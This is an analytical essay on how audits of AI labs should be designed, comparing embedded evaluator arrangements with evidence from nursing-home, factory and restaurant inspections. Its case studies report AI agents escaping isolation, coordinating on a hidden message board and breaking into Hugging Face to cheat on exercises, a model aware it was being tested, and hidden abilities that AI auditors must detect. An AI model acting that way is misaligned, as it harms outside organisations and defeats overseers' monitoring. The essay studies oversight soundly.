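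Facilities can start preparing for an inspection months ahead, even when the exact date is secret. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2026) reports that 74% of nursing home inspections took place 40 to 60 weeks after the previous one. Homes made less effort in the first months after an inspection, when another was very unlikely, and more as the next one approached. Patients were more likely to die during the months of lower effort, and the paper found no sign that sicker patients were the reason.

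Gandhi and colleagues then built a model of how homes respond to the risk of an inspection. They estimate that the threat of inspections saves 886 lives a year. If inspections were just as frequent but could come at any time, they would save about 10% more lives, the same gain as from carrying out 10% more inspections on the current timetable. But some homes would go a long time between visits, so the regulator would have 2.7% less information about quality in an average week. No regulator has tested this on real homes, so the estimated gain relies on the model being right.

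Accreditation is weaker evidence of a hospital's safety than its results during an accreditation visit might suggest. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a 2021 review, found 15 studies in which accreditation was associated with better results for patients and five in which it made no difference. This pattern could arise because hospitals that are already better are more likely to gain accreditation. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare*, which followed hospitals before and after accreditation, reports no significant improvement and a possible rise in deaths that the researchers could not explain.

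### What each design changed

Most research on auditors shows more clearly how an audit design affects reports than how it affects harm. Duflo and colleagues measured how changing auditors' pay affected both reports and pollution, and even in that study the reports improved far more than the pollution did.

| Design feature | Strength of evidence | Effect on accuracy of reports | Effect on harm |
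|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, central pay, repeat measurements and accuracy bonuses together | Strong: randomised trial, but in one Indian state over two years | False "compliant" readings fell by about 80% | Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants |
| Accuracy bonuses alone | Weak: timing within the same trial | Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when bonuses began | Not measured separately |
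| More inspections at random sites | Strong: randomised trial | More citations, but no more extreme polluters found | Little or no fall in pollution |
| Inspectors choose the sites | Moderate: a model built on the trial | Not measured | Three times the pollution cut per visit |
| Buyers enforce worker safety committees | Strong for one year: randomised trial of 84 factories | Not measured | Small gain in safety indicators, none at badly managed factories |
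| Binding contract with published inspections and arbitration | Weak: no comparison group | Public can see the findings, but nobody has measured their accuracy | Most known hazards fixed; effect on deaths unknown |
| Experienced, trained auditors whom the supplier does not pay | Moderate: nearly 17,000 audits, not randomised | More violations recorded | Not measured |
| Inspectors new to the site | Moderate: restaurant records | 27% more violations reported | Not measured |
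| Riskiest sites first in the day | Moderate for the bias; nobody has tested the remedy | About 3% fewer violations cited with each later visit | Not measured |
| Unannounced visits | Moderate: the same hospitals compared week by week | Nursing home ratings exaggerate everyday quality but still help to rank homes | About two fewer deaths per 1,000 hospital patients during visits |
| Unpredictable timing | Moderate: real behaviour, simulated reform | Slightly less up-to-date information | About 10% more lives saved by inspections |

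## Judging the access, pay and publication rights of AI lab auditors

AI labs still choose their own auditors, as Gujarat's factories did before the experiment there. This may do less harm at labs, because most of their assessors are research groups with reputations to protect rather than firms selling cheap reports. But nobody can tell how much less harm it does without a check like the one in Gujarat, where a second team repeated the auditors' measurements.

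### Who works inside which company

In September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would verify that Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how the company trains its models and the finished models. On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also pledged "employee-like access".

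Anthropic acted first. Six METR employees now work in its offices on company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto what they publish, as Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture, get less access and narrower rights to publish. In October Anthropic was in early talks with several more organisations, including Hugging Face.

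OpenAI announced its four agreements in November. Mowshowitz (2026) collected many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and some of the assessors published their own.

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
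| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a separate test of OpenAI's monitors has only preliminary agreement |
| Transluce | Find out how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and the gaming of rewards | Six weeks from early December; a fuller assessment planned for early 2027 |
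| Goodfire | Study models' internal workings to help monitor and debug training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |

Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because OpenAI set them up voluntarily, but says they fall short of Altman's pledge. Transluce agrees about its own pilot, writing that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI told NPR, for *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The lack of standards is a fair reason to start small, but the pilots still offer less than Altman promised.

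### The White House accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which both have safety frameworks, did not sign. The accord contained four commitments and no dates. On December 3 the White House published deadlines, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). Most of these deadlines would be easy to meet on paper.

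| Deadline | Commitment | The least a company could do |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Rename an existing team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Sign a contract for a narrow review of documents |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Choose distant dates |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Write undemanding standards |
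| 31 January 2027 | Aim for independent board members to meet as a committee and check compliance | Postpone the meeting, having aimed to hold it |

The commitments are voluntary, carry no penalties and set no deadline for the auditor to finish. A company that hires its auditor on the last permitted day and holds its board meeting on the last day of January gives the auditor 31 days. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI should end around the middle of January, so the board might have its findings in time. Apollo's four months run well past the meeting. A committee that meets on schedule may therefore have to review compliance using mostly what management tells it, even though an outside auditor was supposed to solve that problem.

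The accord makes it easy to check whether each of the six has an auditor by New Year's Day, because any that doesn't will have publicly missed a deadline. The next things to ask for are the auditor's name, the scope of the contract and the date of the first report.

### Who chooses and who pays

No outside body assigned any of these assessors to a lab. OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them on grounds of security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Any company with secrets would want this power, but a lab could also use it to keep out someone who asks awkward questions. Transluce could guard against this by publishing how many of its staff OpenAI turned down and on which grounds.

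Payment terms vary more. Transluce and its staff take no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and a workspace. Apollo generally asks its clients to pay a market rate. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo says it refuses any fee that depends on the result, takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and excludes staff with a financial interest in the company concerned.

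These rules stop a lab from paying for a particular answer, but they do much less about the assessor's hope of being hired again. Suppose an assessor has an income of $10 million a year, including $3 million from one lab. Even if the fee doesn't depend on the result, the assessor could lose 30% of its income by offending that lab. If six labs instead each put $500,000 into a common fund that pays the assessor the same $3 million, losing one lab's contribution would reduce its income by only 5%. A central fund was part of the design that worked in Gujarat.

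Donations avoid the problem but are hard to raise. In a progress report, Apollo Research (2024) said it was still looking for philanthropists who would make long-term commitments of at least $1 million a year, and that its leaders spent a lot of their time on fundraising. An assessor in that position has a reason to accept a lab's money even if it would prefer not to.

Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR's embedded team works on Anthropic's equipment and in its offices, which makes operational independence hard to achieve in full. This dependence is tolerable as long as METR can keep its own notes and publish after the team leaves.

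Goodfire is an example of how the line between auditor and supplier can blur. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing that much money is some evidence of independence. But Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The work could make OpenAI's models safer, which matters more than what it is called, but it does not count as an audit.

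### Too few people

Apollo has a team of six and four months to assess four broad claims about OpenAI's models, an average of six person-months per claim. METR has six people at Anthropic and is also working on OpenAI's models.

The accord adds to the demand because six companies need an auditor by the same night. The few groups with experience of frontier models cannot take on every company at once, so some companies will probably turn to large consulting or accounting firms, which can find staff but know less about AI. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. Repeatable tests would also ease the shortage, because a less experienced team can rerun a test designed by experts.

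### Talking to staff

Auditors who read only what managers give them will tend to miss problems the managers don't know about. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". By her reading of the terms, only two of OpenAI's four assessors can talk to employees, and none can read the Slack messages in which staff discuss their work.

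Apollo may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people. That helps assessors who know whom to ask for, but it doesn't help a worried engineer who wants to approach them in private.

Internal messages could settle questions that formal documents cannot, such as why somebody at OpenAI approved the company's interpretation of its rule in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. A policy document might show only when that person approved it.

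OpenAI's staff may also be wary of outsiders because the company fired three safety researchers in October. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026), OpenAI said an internal investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information, which it called a "significant breach of trust". The researchers said that working with outside safety groups was part of their jobs. One of them had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

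In their open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told OpenAI's oversight bodies that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They have an obvious interest in saying so, and OpenAI may have had good grounds for the firings that it cannot publish. Either way, an employee deciding whether to talk to an assessor will remember that three people who worked with outsiders lost their jobs. With very little sacrifice, OpenAI could adopt a written rule on what staff may tell an assessor and promise not to discipline anyone for following it.

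### The dispute over Apollo's scope

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that auditors work from claims. A lab states what it believes about the safety of its models, and the evaluator tries to verify or falsify each statement. The method works best when one piece of evidence could disprove the claim. If Marlow claims that nobody used its new model without the filter between March and June, a single entry in the access log could prove it wrong. Almost no evidence could disprove a vague claim such as "Marlow manages its models responsibly."

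Apollo and OpenAI agreed on four claims for the pilot:

1. Training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control.
2. Strong tests and attacks do not draw out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

These are ambitious. The third is especially useful because it concerns what models did in ordinary work, not in a test. It also requires the most access, since a single unexamined set of records could contain a counterexample.

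In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training", as Faisal reported in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He added that OpenAI was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence its decisions while the two sides were still talking.

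In November, OpenAI said that the first stage of Apollo's access would include public and unreleased models, training data, monitoring systems, behaviours that the monitors had flagged, and researchers who could explain them. One part of one model's training is much less than that. Chen's word "initial" suggests that OpenAI meant to widen the access later, but the November list already described the first stage. If Meinke described the offer accurately, Apollo has the better case on OpenAI's own published terms, although OpenAI had left itself some discretion by promising "selected" models and "relevant" data.

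The narrow scope would badly weaken the results. Records from one part of one model's training are mainly relevant to the first claim, and only for that model. They contain nothing about whether other models attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them. Nightingale wrote in a memo that the access wasn't enough to assess the claims in Apollo's scope.

Apollo had said earlier that the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). It went ahead partly because OpenAI agreed to let it explain the limits of its work publicly, a right that Apollo calls "meta-transparency" and regards as essential. Meinke's public complaint gave Apollo some bargaining power and let outsiders learn about the problem months before any report was due. An assessor barred from speaking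 publicly would have had to accept the narrower scope or quit without saying why.

The talks were still going on on December 5. Whatever their outcome, readers of Apollo's reports should check for a verdict on each of the four claims. "We could not tell" is an acceptable verdict, and is much more informative than a general statement that Apollo found no serious problems.

### Can an auditor surprise a lab?

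An unannounced inspector sees a nursing home before the managers can call in extra nurses. The embedded teams can't surprise a lab this way, since everyone there knows about them, though a long stay can provide part of the same benefit. Marlow could behave unusually well for a week, but it would struggle to keep that up for a year while also shipping products. METR's continuing access to Anthropic is therefore better in this respect than any of the short pilots.

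Old records are another substitute, because nobody can change past behaviour. Transluce will receive a large number of transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. They would be most useful if Transluce drew a random sample itself. If OpenAI picks them, it could leave out the embarrassing ones, even if it doesn't alter those it shares.

The inspectors in Gujarat did better when they could decide where to look, and METR has part of that freedom at OpenAI. It can choose what to search for in the agreed training run, but it cannot examine another run that looks more worrying. OpenAI chose its largest run, and METR may or may not have made the same choice.

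### What auditors can publish

METR had the right to publish its first report under its new access without a veto, but Anthropic still redacted most of the key evidence. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable concern, since a report that helped competitors build powerful models faster could itself increase the danger. But it applies to much of the report, because the subject was how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research.

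METR handled the redactions well. It had kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had made any and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain. A second reader should see ambiguous evidence, since two competent people could come to different conclusions about it. Anthropic could let another outside group read the full version in confidence and publish whether it agrees.

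OpenAI's terms restrict its assessors in more ways. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also needs OpenAI's formal confirmation ("attestation") before it can publish information it learned only from talking to employees.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week in October. Apollo can report this if it finds the gap in the logs or if OpenAI confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, but the public does not hear about the monitor. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, and a good auditor would want to corroborate the story anyway. Under this rule, though, a report with several refused confirmations deserves suspicion, even if the rest is reassuring.

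Transluce faces the most serious restriction. It will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models, which are the ones outsiders can least examine for themselves. If that model lies to its users, Transluce cannot tell the public. Its full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety on behalf of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody outside management would know. Transluce can also complain directly to the committee about access or redactions, and it will report which access requests OpenAI refused.

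OpenAI can also ask for delays. Its September principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). A delay makes sense for a working jailbreak, which criminals could copy from the report, but it makes little sense for a finding that nobody was watching the monitors. A fixed limit on delays would help because models change quickly. If an assessor finds a fault in March and OpenAI takes 90 days to fix it, the report will come out in June. If a new model comes out in May, many customers will already have stopped using the one the report describes.

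### Is it better to be inside?

The case for embedding auditors in labs is that outsiders who test a finished model arrive too late. Apollo Research argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Outside tests also tend to be rushed. Before the release of GPT-6 Astra, Apollo had three days with a near-final version and could read the model's reasoning on only two of them. The model rarely misbehaved, but it often mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* reports that, given these mentions and the short time, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

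Running the same test for longer would not stop the model from suspecting that it is being tested. Embedding auditors in the lab is better because they can examine what models did while staff were using them for real work. Apollo would benefit from being let in, but the three-day test is still persuasive because Apollo admitted that its own work had shown little.

The argument against embedding auditors in a lab is that people who work inside a company come to see things as the company does, which regulators call capture. A month before METR's team began working inside Anthropic, Gyges argued that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it was too close to the company, had too few staff, and had no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre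 that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges is right that this overstates the evaluators' authority. A bank supervisor represents a government that can punish the bank, whereas METR works inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it.

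People also move between assessors and labs. Balesni, one of the three researchers whom OpenAI fired, had helped found Apollo before joining OpenAI. Such moves help each side understand the other, but they also give an assessor who hopes to work at a lab a reason not to offend it. OpenAI has protocols on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. The length of the cooling-off period matters most, since a month would do little to prevent conflicts of interest.

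So far METR has not behaved like a captured auditor. Its November report on Anthropic alarmed people in the field and led to calls for new regulation, according to NPR. But this is only one report, from the first weeks of the arrangement, and capture usually takes longer. Florida's restaurant inspectors recorded fewer violations at places they already knew, without any sign of corruption. METR could reduce the same risk by replacing two of its six people every few months. The newcomers would notice things the others had stopped noticing, and the four who stayed would remember where to look.

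Embedding assessors in a lab is worthwhile if they can still leave and say why. It should not replace attacks by outsiders who have no relationship with the lab, because they have nothing to lose by embarrassing it.

### Placing an audit on a scale

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four assurance levels that express how hard an audit would be to fool. At the lowest level, an auditor can say little more than that nothing alarming appeared in what the company provided. At the next two levels, auditors rely progressively less on the company's word. At the highest level, the auditor has looked for deliberate deception, so the conclusion should hold even if the company tried to mislead.

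Transluce's pilot is somewhat above the lowest level. It lasts only six weeks, but Transluce can read models' raw reasoning and internal tests. METR has deeper and longer access to Anthropic. Both arrangements are far below the highest level, which would also require auditors to fully understand the company's hardware and governance.

The levels work well alongside Apollo's claims because a claim specifies what the auditor examined, and the level shows how much the auditor had to take on trust. "Marlow's filter was on from March to June" is much more credible if the auditor pulled the logs from the servers than if Marlow emailed them.

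### A scoring sheet

The sheet below scores an audit arrangement on six questions, each worth up to two points. The questions draw on design features that researchers have tested in other industries and some that are only plausible. Nobody has tested whether AI labs with higher totals have fewer incidents, so the total measures the quality of the arrangement, not the safety of the company.

| Question | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
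|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The company | The company, from a list that outsiders approved | An outside body |
| Who pays? | The company, which also decides whether to hire the auditor again | Someone else, but the auditor relies on the company for equipment or computing power | A common fund or other outside source that covers everything |
| What can the auditor see? | The finished model | Internal material within limits that the company sets | Most of what an employee could see |
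| Can the auditor surprise the company? | No | Partly, through a long stay or records from before the audit | Yes, with unannounced checks |
| What can the auditor publish? | The company can keep whole findings secret | All main conclusions, but the company can remove evidence | Whatever the auditor or an outside referee thinks safe |
| Who makes sure that problems get fixed? | Only the managers responsible | A board committee sees the full findings, or the auditor can check again later | Someone outside the company can order a fix and a new test |

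The two arrangements with the clearest terms score as follows.

| Question | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | 0: Anthropic chose METR | 0: OpenAI chose Transluce and approves its staff |
| Pay | 1: Anthropic's criteria rule out financial dependence, but METR uses its offices and equipment | 1: no fee, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Access | 2: employee-like | 1: a handful of models and selected tests |
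| Surprise | 1: continuing presence | 1: transcripts from before the pilot |
| Publication | 1: METR could state its main conclusions, but Anthropic cut most of the key evidence | 0: no results on internal-only models |
| Follow-up | 1: METR can see whether Anthropic acts but cannot make it | 1: full report to a board committee, and a second assessment planned |
| **Total out of 12** | **6** | **4** |

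Another scorer could reasonably change either total by a point or two. The individual rows are more useful than the totals because the row that matters depends on the question. Transluce's zero for publication outweighs all the other scores for someone worried about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but someone who wants to know whether OpenAI's tests can detect a deceptive released model can largely ignore it.

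Both arrangements get no credit for how the auditor is chosen, and the accord's six signatories could change that without waiting for a law. They could pay into one fund and let a body that none of them controls assign the auditors. Because so few groups are qualified, that body would have few options at first, and auditors would sometimes review labs where they have friends or former colleagues. But an auditor whose next job no longer depended on the lab would be freer to write a harsher report.

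## Whether compliance has tracked risk at AI labs so far

No published study appears to relate AI companies' compliance with their frameworks to the harm their models cause. There is little data even on whether safeguards work outside tests. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues reported important gaps in that evidence, which they attributed partly to models, defences and attacks changing before anyone can collect systematic data on a safeguard in use.

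A researcher who ran such a study on today's public data would probably find that better compliance goes with more incidents. Anthropic and OpenAI had the two best grades in the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index, and they also disclosed the year's best-known break-ins by AI agents. A more likely explanation than compliance itself is that both companies have very capable models, run a lot of hacking tests, and publish at least some of what goes wrong.

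The remaining evidence comes from individual cases. In each, a commitment, an audit or an accident may have affected the outcome, and it is often possible to tell which.

### Anthropic's biological safeguards

The best case that compliance has tracked risk began on May 22, 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections that its policy required for models past certain thresholds. In one of the company's trials, people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Opus 4 scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those with only the internet. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not determined that the model was over the threshold, but could no longer rule it out as it had for every earlier model.

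The policy therefore changed what Anthropic released. The company added classifiers, separate AI models that screen requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of dangerous material. It also protected the weights with more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people approve access and a cap on how fast data could leave its systems. Because the weights are a very large file, the cap would slow a theft and give the security team time to notice it.

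Anthropic had measured how well the classifiers resisted jailbreaks before it needed them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that 183 people attacked for more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be usable, so the team built a version that refused fewer. Of 10,000 machine-written attacks, 86% succeeded against the unprotected model and 4.4% against the model protected by the new version. In a week-long public challenge to break that version, four of 339 participants got through all eight stages, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

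The case is a little weaker because Sharma and colleagues published their results more than three months before Anthropic released Opus 4, so the company might have used the classifiers anyway. But classifiers use computing power and annoy some customers, and the threshold determined when Anthropic had to accept those drawbacks. I would credit the policy at least with when the classifiers were deployed, and probably with some of the effort that went into building them.

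The protection was real but limited. Days after the release, Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, reported that a colleague had needed about six hours to get more than 15 pages of instructions for a chemical weapon out of Opus 4. That is far longer than the 10 minutes UK AISI needed for an unnamed 2024 system, but a determined group could easily put in that much expert time. Later versions did better, and Claude Fable 5 withstood FAR.AI's tests in July 2026.

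Those tests also allow a crude comparison between companies. All four models came from developers with frameworks, so having a framework cannot explain why two withstood the attacks and two were broken for less than $300. The two that withstood them came from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose frameworks also received the highest scores from SaferAI. If framework quality made no difference, this match would still happen by chance one time in six, because there are six ways to pick two companies out of four. The match weakly suggests that better frameworks go with stronger safeguards. It doesn't show whether the frameworks or the safeguards came first, and Google, whose model was one of the two that were broken, had also added biological safeguards in 2025.

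Nobody can say whether Anthropic's safeguards have stopped anyone from making a weapon, because the necessary data is missing. Anthropic might have a partial count of the people who tried to make one with Claude's help, but no one knows what those people did after the classifiers blocked them.

### Misuse that the commitment did not cover

In mid-September 2025, four months after switching on its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude to break into organisations around the world. It described the campaign that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* and attributed it, with high confidence, to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group went after about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done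 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of decisions.

None of this shows that ASL-3 failed, because the classifiers covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic's policy had no threshold for hacking that would have required similar protection. Even while the espionage was going on that September, a compliance reviewer could have accurately reported that every ASL-3 safeguard was in order.

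Ordinary account monitoring limited the damage. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the campaign, banned the accounts and warned the victims. It had used the same approach that summer, when it reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. In both cases, Anthropic caught people who had already done some harm. Monitoring shortens a campaign, but the classifiers were meant to stop a dangerous answer from reaching the user at all.

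Anthropic's compliance therefore tracked risk in one area but not in another during the same year. The company strengthened its protections against biological misuse when its policy required it to. Over the same months, Claude became useful enough at hacking for a state to build a campaign around it, but this triggered no new requirements under the policy.

### What changed after METR's reviews

Between October 2025 and May 2026, METR reviewed three of Anthropic's arguments about risk. Two were about sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. The third was about AI automating research.

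| Review | METR's view of the conclusion | Main dispute | What Anthropic revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Agreed that sabotage risk was very low | The model might pursue bad aims "instinctively", without reasoning that a monitor could read | Text of the report, over several drafts |
| March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 | Agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible | Tests of the model's behaviour might miss problems, partly because it could recognise a test | Text, in a second version that METR also reviewed |
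| May 2026, automated research | Agreed that the risk was very low, but not on the evidence in the report | Anthropic relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no" | Text, with an updated version expected |

The first of these has the clearest record of an audit having an effect. An earlier draft of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists three significant issues and nine minor ones. Some of those 12 were new, so Anthropic and METR must have settled more than 11 of the original 23. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm assumptions that the argument depended on and to provide evidence of how accurate its monitors were.

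The later reviews were more critical of the reasoning, but the verdict stayed the same. In March, METR pointed to minor misbehaviour that Anthropic had missed in its own assessment, which suggested that there might be more. In May, METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the original report. It also objected that Anthropic had considered full automation of research but overlooked the danger from a large speed-up before that point.

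Both times, the conclusion held up only because of evidence from outside the reports, including the fact that people had been using Opus 4.6 without any publicly known disaster. This reasoning is sensible, but that kind of evidence arrives only after release, and it depends on somebody looking for problems. Anthropic learned in August 2026 that a Claude model had broken into another organisation's systems in January, so for seven months the record had looked better than it was.

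METR also recommended changes to Anthropic's practices, such as better tracking of incidents and deeper study of test awareness. But the summaries of all three reviews describe revisions to documents, and none mentions a safeguard that Anthropic strengthened as a result. This resembles the pattern in Gujarat, where reports improved far more than pollution fell.

Attacking a product seems to lead to repairs more directly than criticizing a risk report, because a working attack is hard to dispute, while a company can respond to criticism of a report by rewriting the text. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks online, and showed that an attack using them worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed both within one business day, according to *OpenAI partners with US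 CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a summary of the company's own account.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In May 2026, OpenAI was training research models it never planned to release. Its agents were supposed to work alone and offline, but on May 12 one of them left a note for others on a shared internal server. Two weeks later an agent had reached the internet. An OpenAI team noticed signs of both before the end of the month, but the leaders who had to respond in July did not know how serious those signs were, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

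On July 4 the agents' activity knocked the server out. OpenAI's security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the agents' message board, and hacking tests resumed. By July 8 the agents had built another board. They were working on a set of 898 exercises, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved, and agents stuck on those began looking for ways to cheat. Within days they broke into Hugging Face's systems and took some private data. On July 16 Hugging Face announced a break-in. OpenAI's own alarm went off on July 19, and the company connected the alarm to the break-in the next day, more than seven weeks after its staff had seen the first signs.

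The attack did not help the agents. Many already had an answer that the scoring system would have accepted, but they wrongly believed that the system would also check how they had found the answer.

It is hard to establish whether OpenAI broke a commitment. The company's main framework required safeguards before release for a model at the "High" threshold, but required them during development only for a model at the "Critical" threshold, according to the April 2025 version. OpenAI has described the main model in the attack as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had released. The first model it designated as Critical was a different one, Astra. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written around legal requirements, covers released models and "in some cases" internal ones that might get around oversight. A reviewer could reasonably argue that agents escaping their isolation are such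 a case. California alleges in its lawsuit that the company broke its own policies.

If OpenAI complied with its framework, then a company can comply and still lose control of hundreds of agents. If it did not, the attack on Hugging Face is an example of real harm following a breach of the framework, which is what someone who believes compliance lowers risk would predict. The court may settle whether OpenAI complied.

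OpenAI's reconstruction is better evidence about safeguards than about commitments. The version of the model that customers use has extra instructions and controls that were missing from the tests. Adding ChatGPT's instructions and software could reduce the model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also calculated that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Before the attack, the company monitored many training runs and most internal coding work, but not these tests.

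I would discount those figures somewhat, because OpenAI improved its monitors after studying the attack, which made that attack easier to catch. But a hundredfold difference would still be large even if the figures were considerably exaggerated. The safeguards probably worked, but OpenAI had not switched them on where they were needed.

Apollo Research argues that no test of a finished model could have caught this. That is hard to dispute for the main model, since a model that a company never releases never gets a pre-release test. The argument is less clear for GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part in the attack and which outsiders had tested before launch. But testing it with customers' safeguards in place would have told them little about how it behaves without those safeguards. An assessor working inside the lab could have read the records from May. But OpenAI's own staff saw warning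 signs that month, so an assessor would have helped only by alerting someone with the authority to stop the tests.

### What METR's investigation added

OpenAI invited two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. They spent six days at the company over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) established that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that people had previously thought one or two agents were responsible.

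METR's investigation had less influence on what OpenAI did next. The company restricted risky work immediately after the attack, before the investigators first arrived on July 29. Their scope excluded OpenAI's planned fixes, its handling of the incident, and most of what had gone wrong during training. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It also disclosed that the investigators knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their decisions about wording, though they stand by their conclusions.

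The amount of material was another problem. Three people could not read about 1,300 extremely long transcripts in six days, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they called "often-unreliable". *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) found that reliability depends on what the auditor needs. When allowed to raise false alarms on 5% of innocent transcripts, the best AI auditors caught nearly all cases of cheating on a task and about 80% of cases in which a model hid its abilities.

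That accuracy is adequate for detecting common problems but not rare ones. Suppose a lab has 10,000 transcripts, and models hide their abilities in 100 of them. The AI auditor would flag 80 of those, but it would also wrongly flag 495 of the other 9,900 (5%). Only 80 of the 575 flags, or 14%, would be correct, and the auditor would miss 20 cases. METR was studying an attack that hundreds of agents had joined, so it was very unlikely to miss the main events. An assessor checking a claim that something never happened would have a much harder task.

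### OpenAI's two pauses

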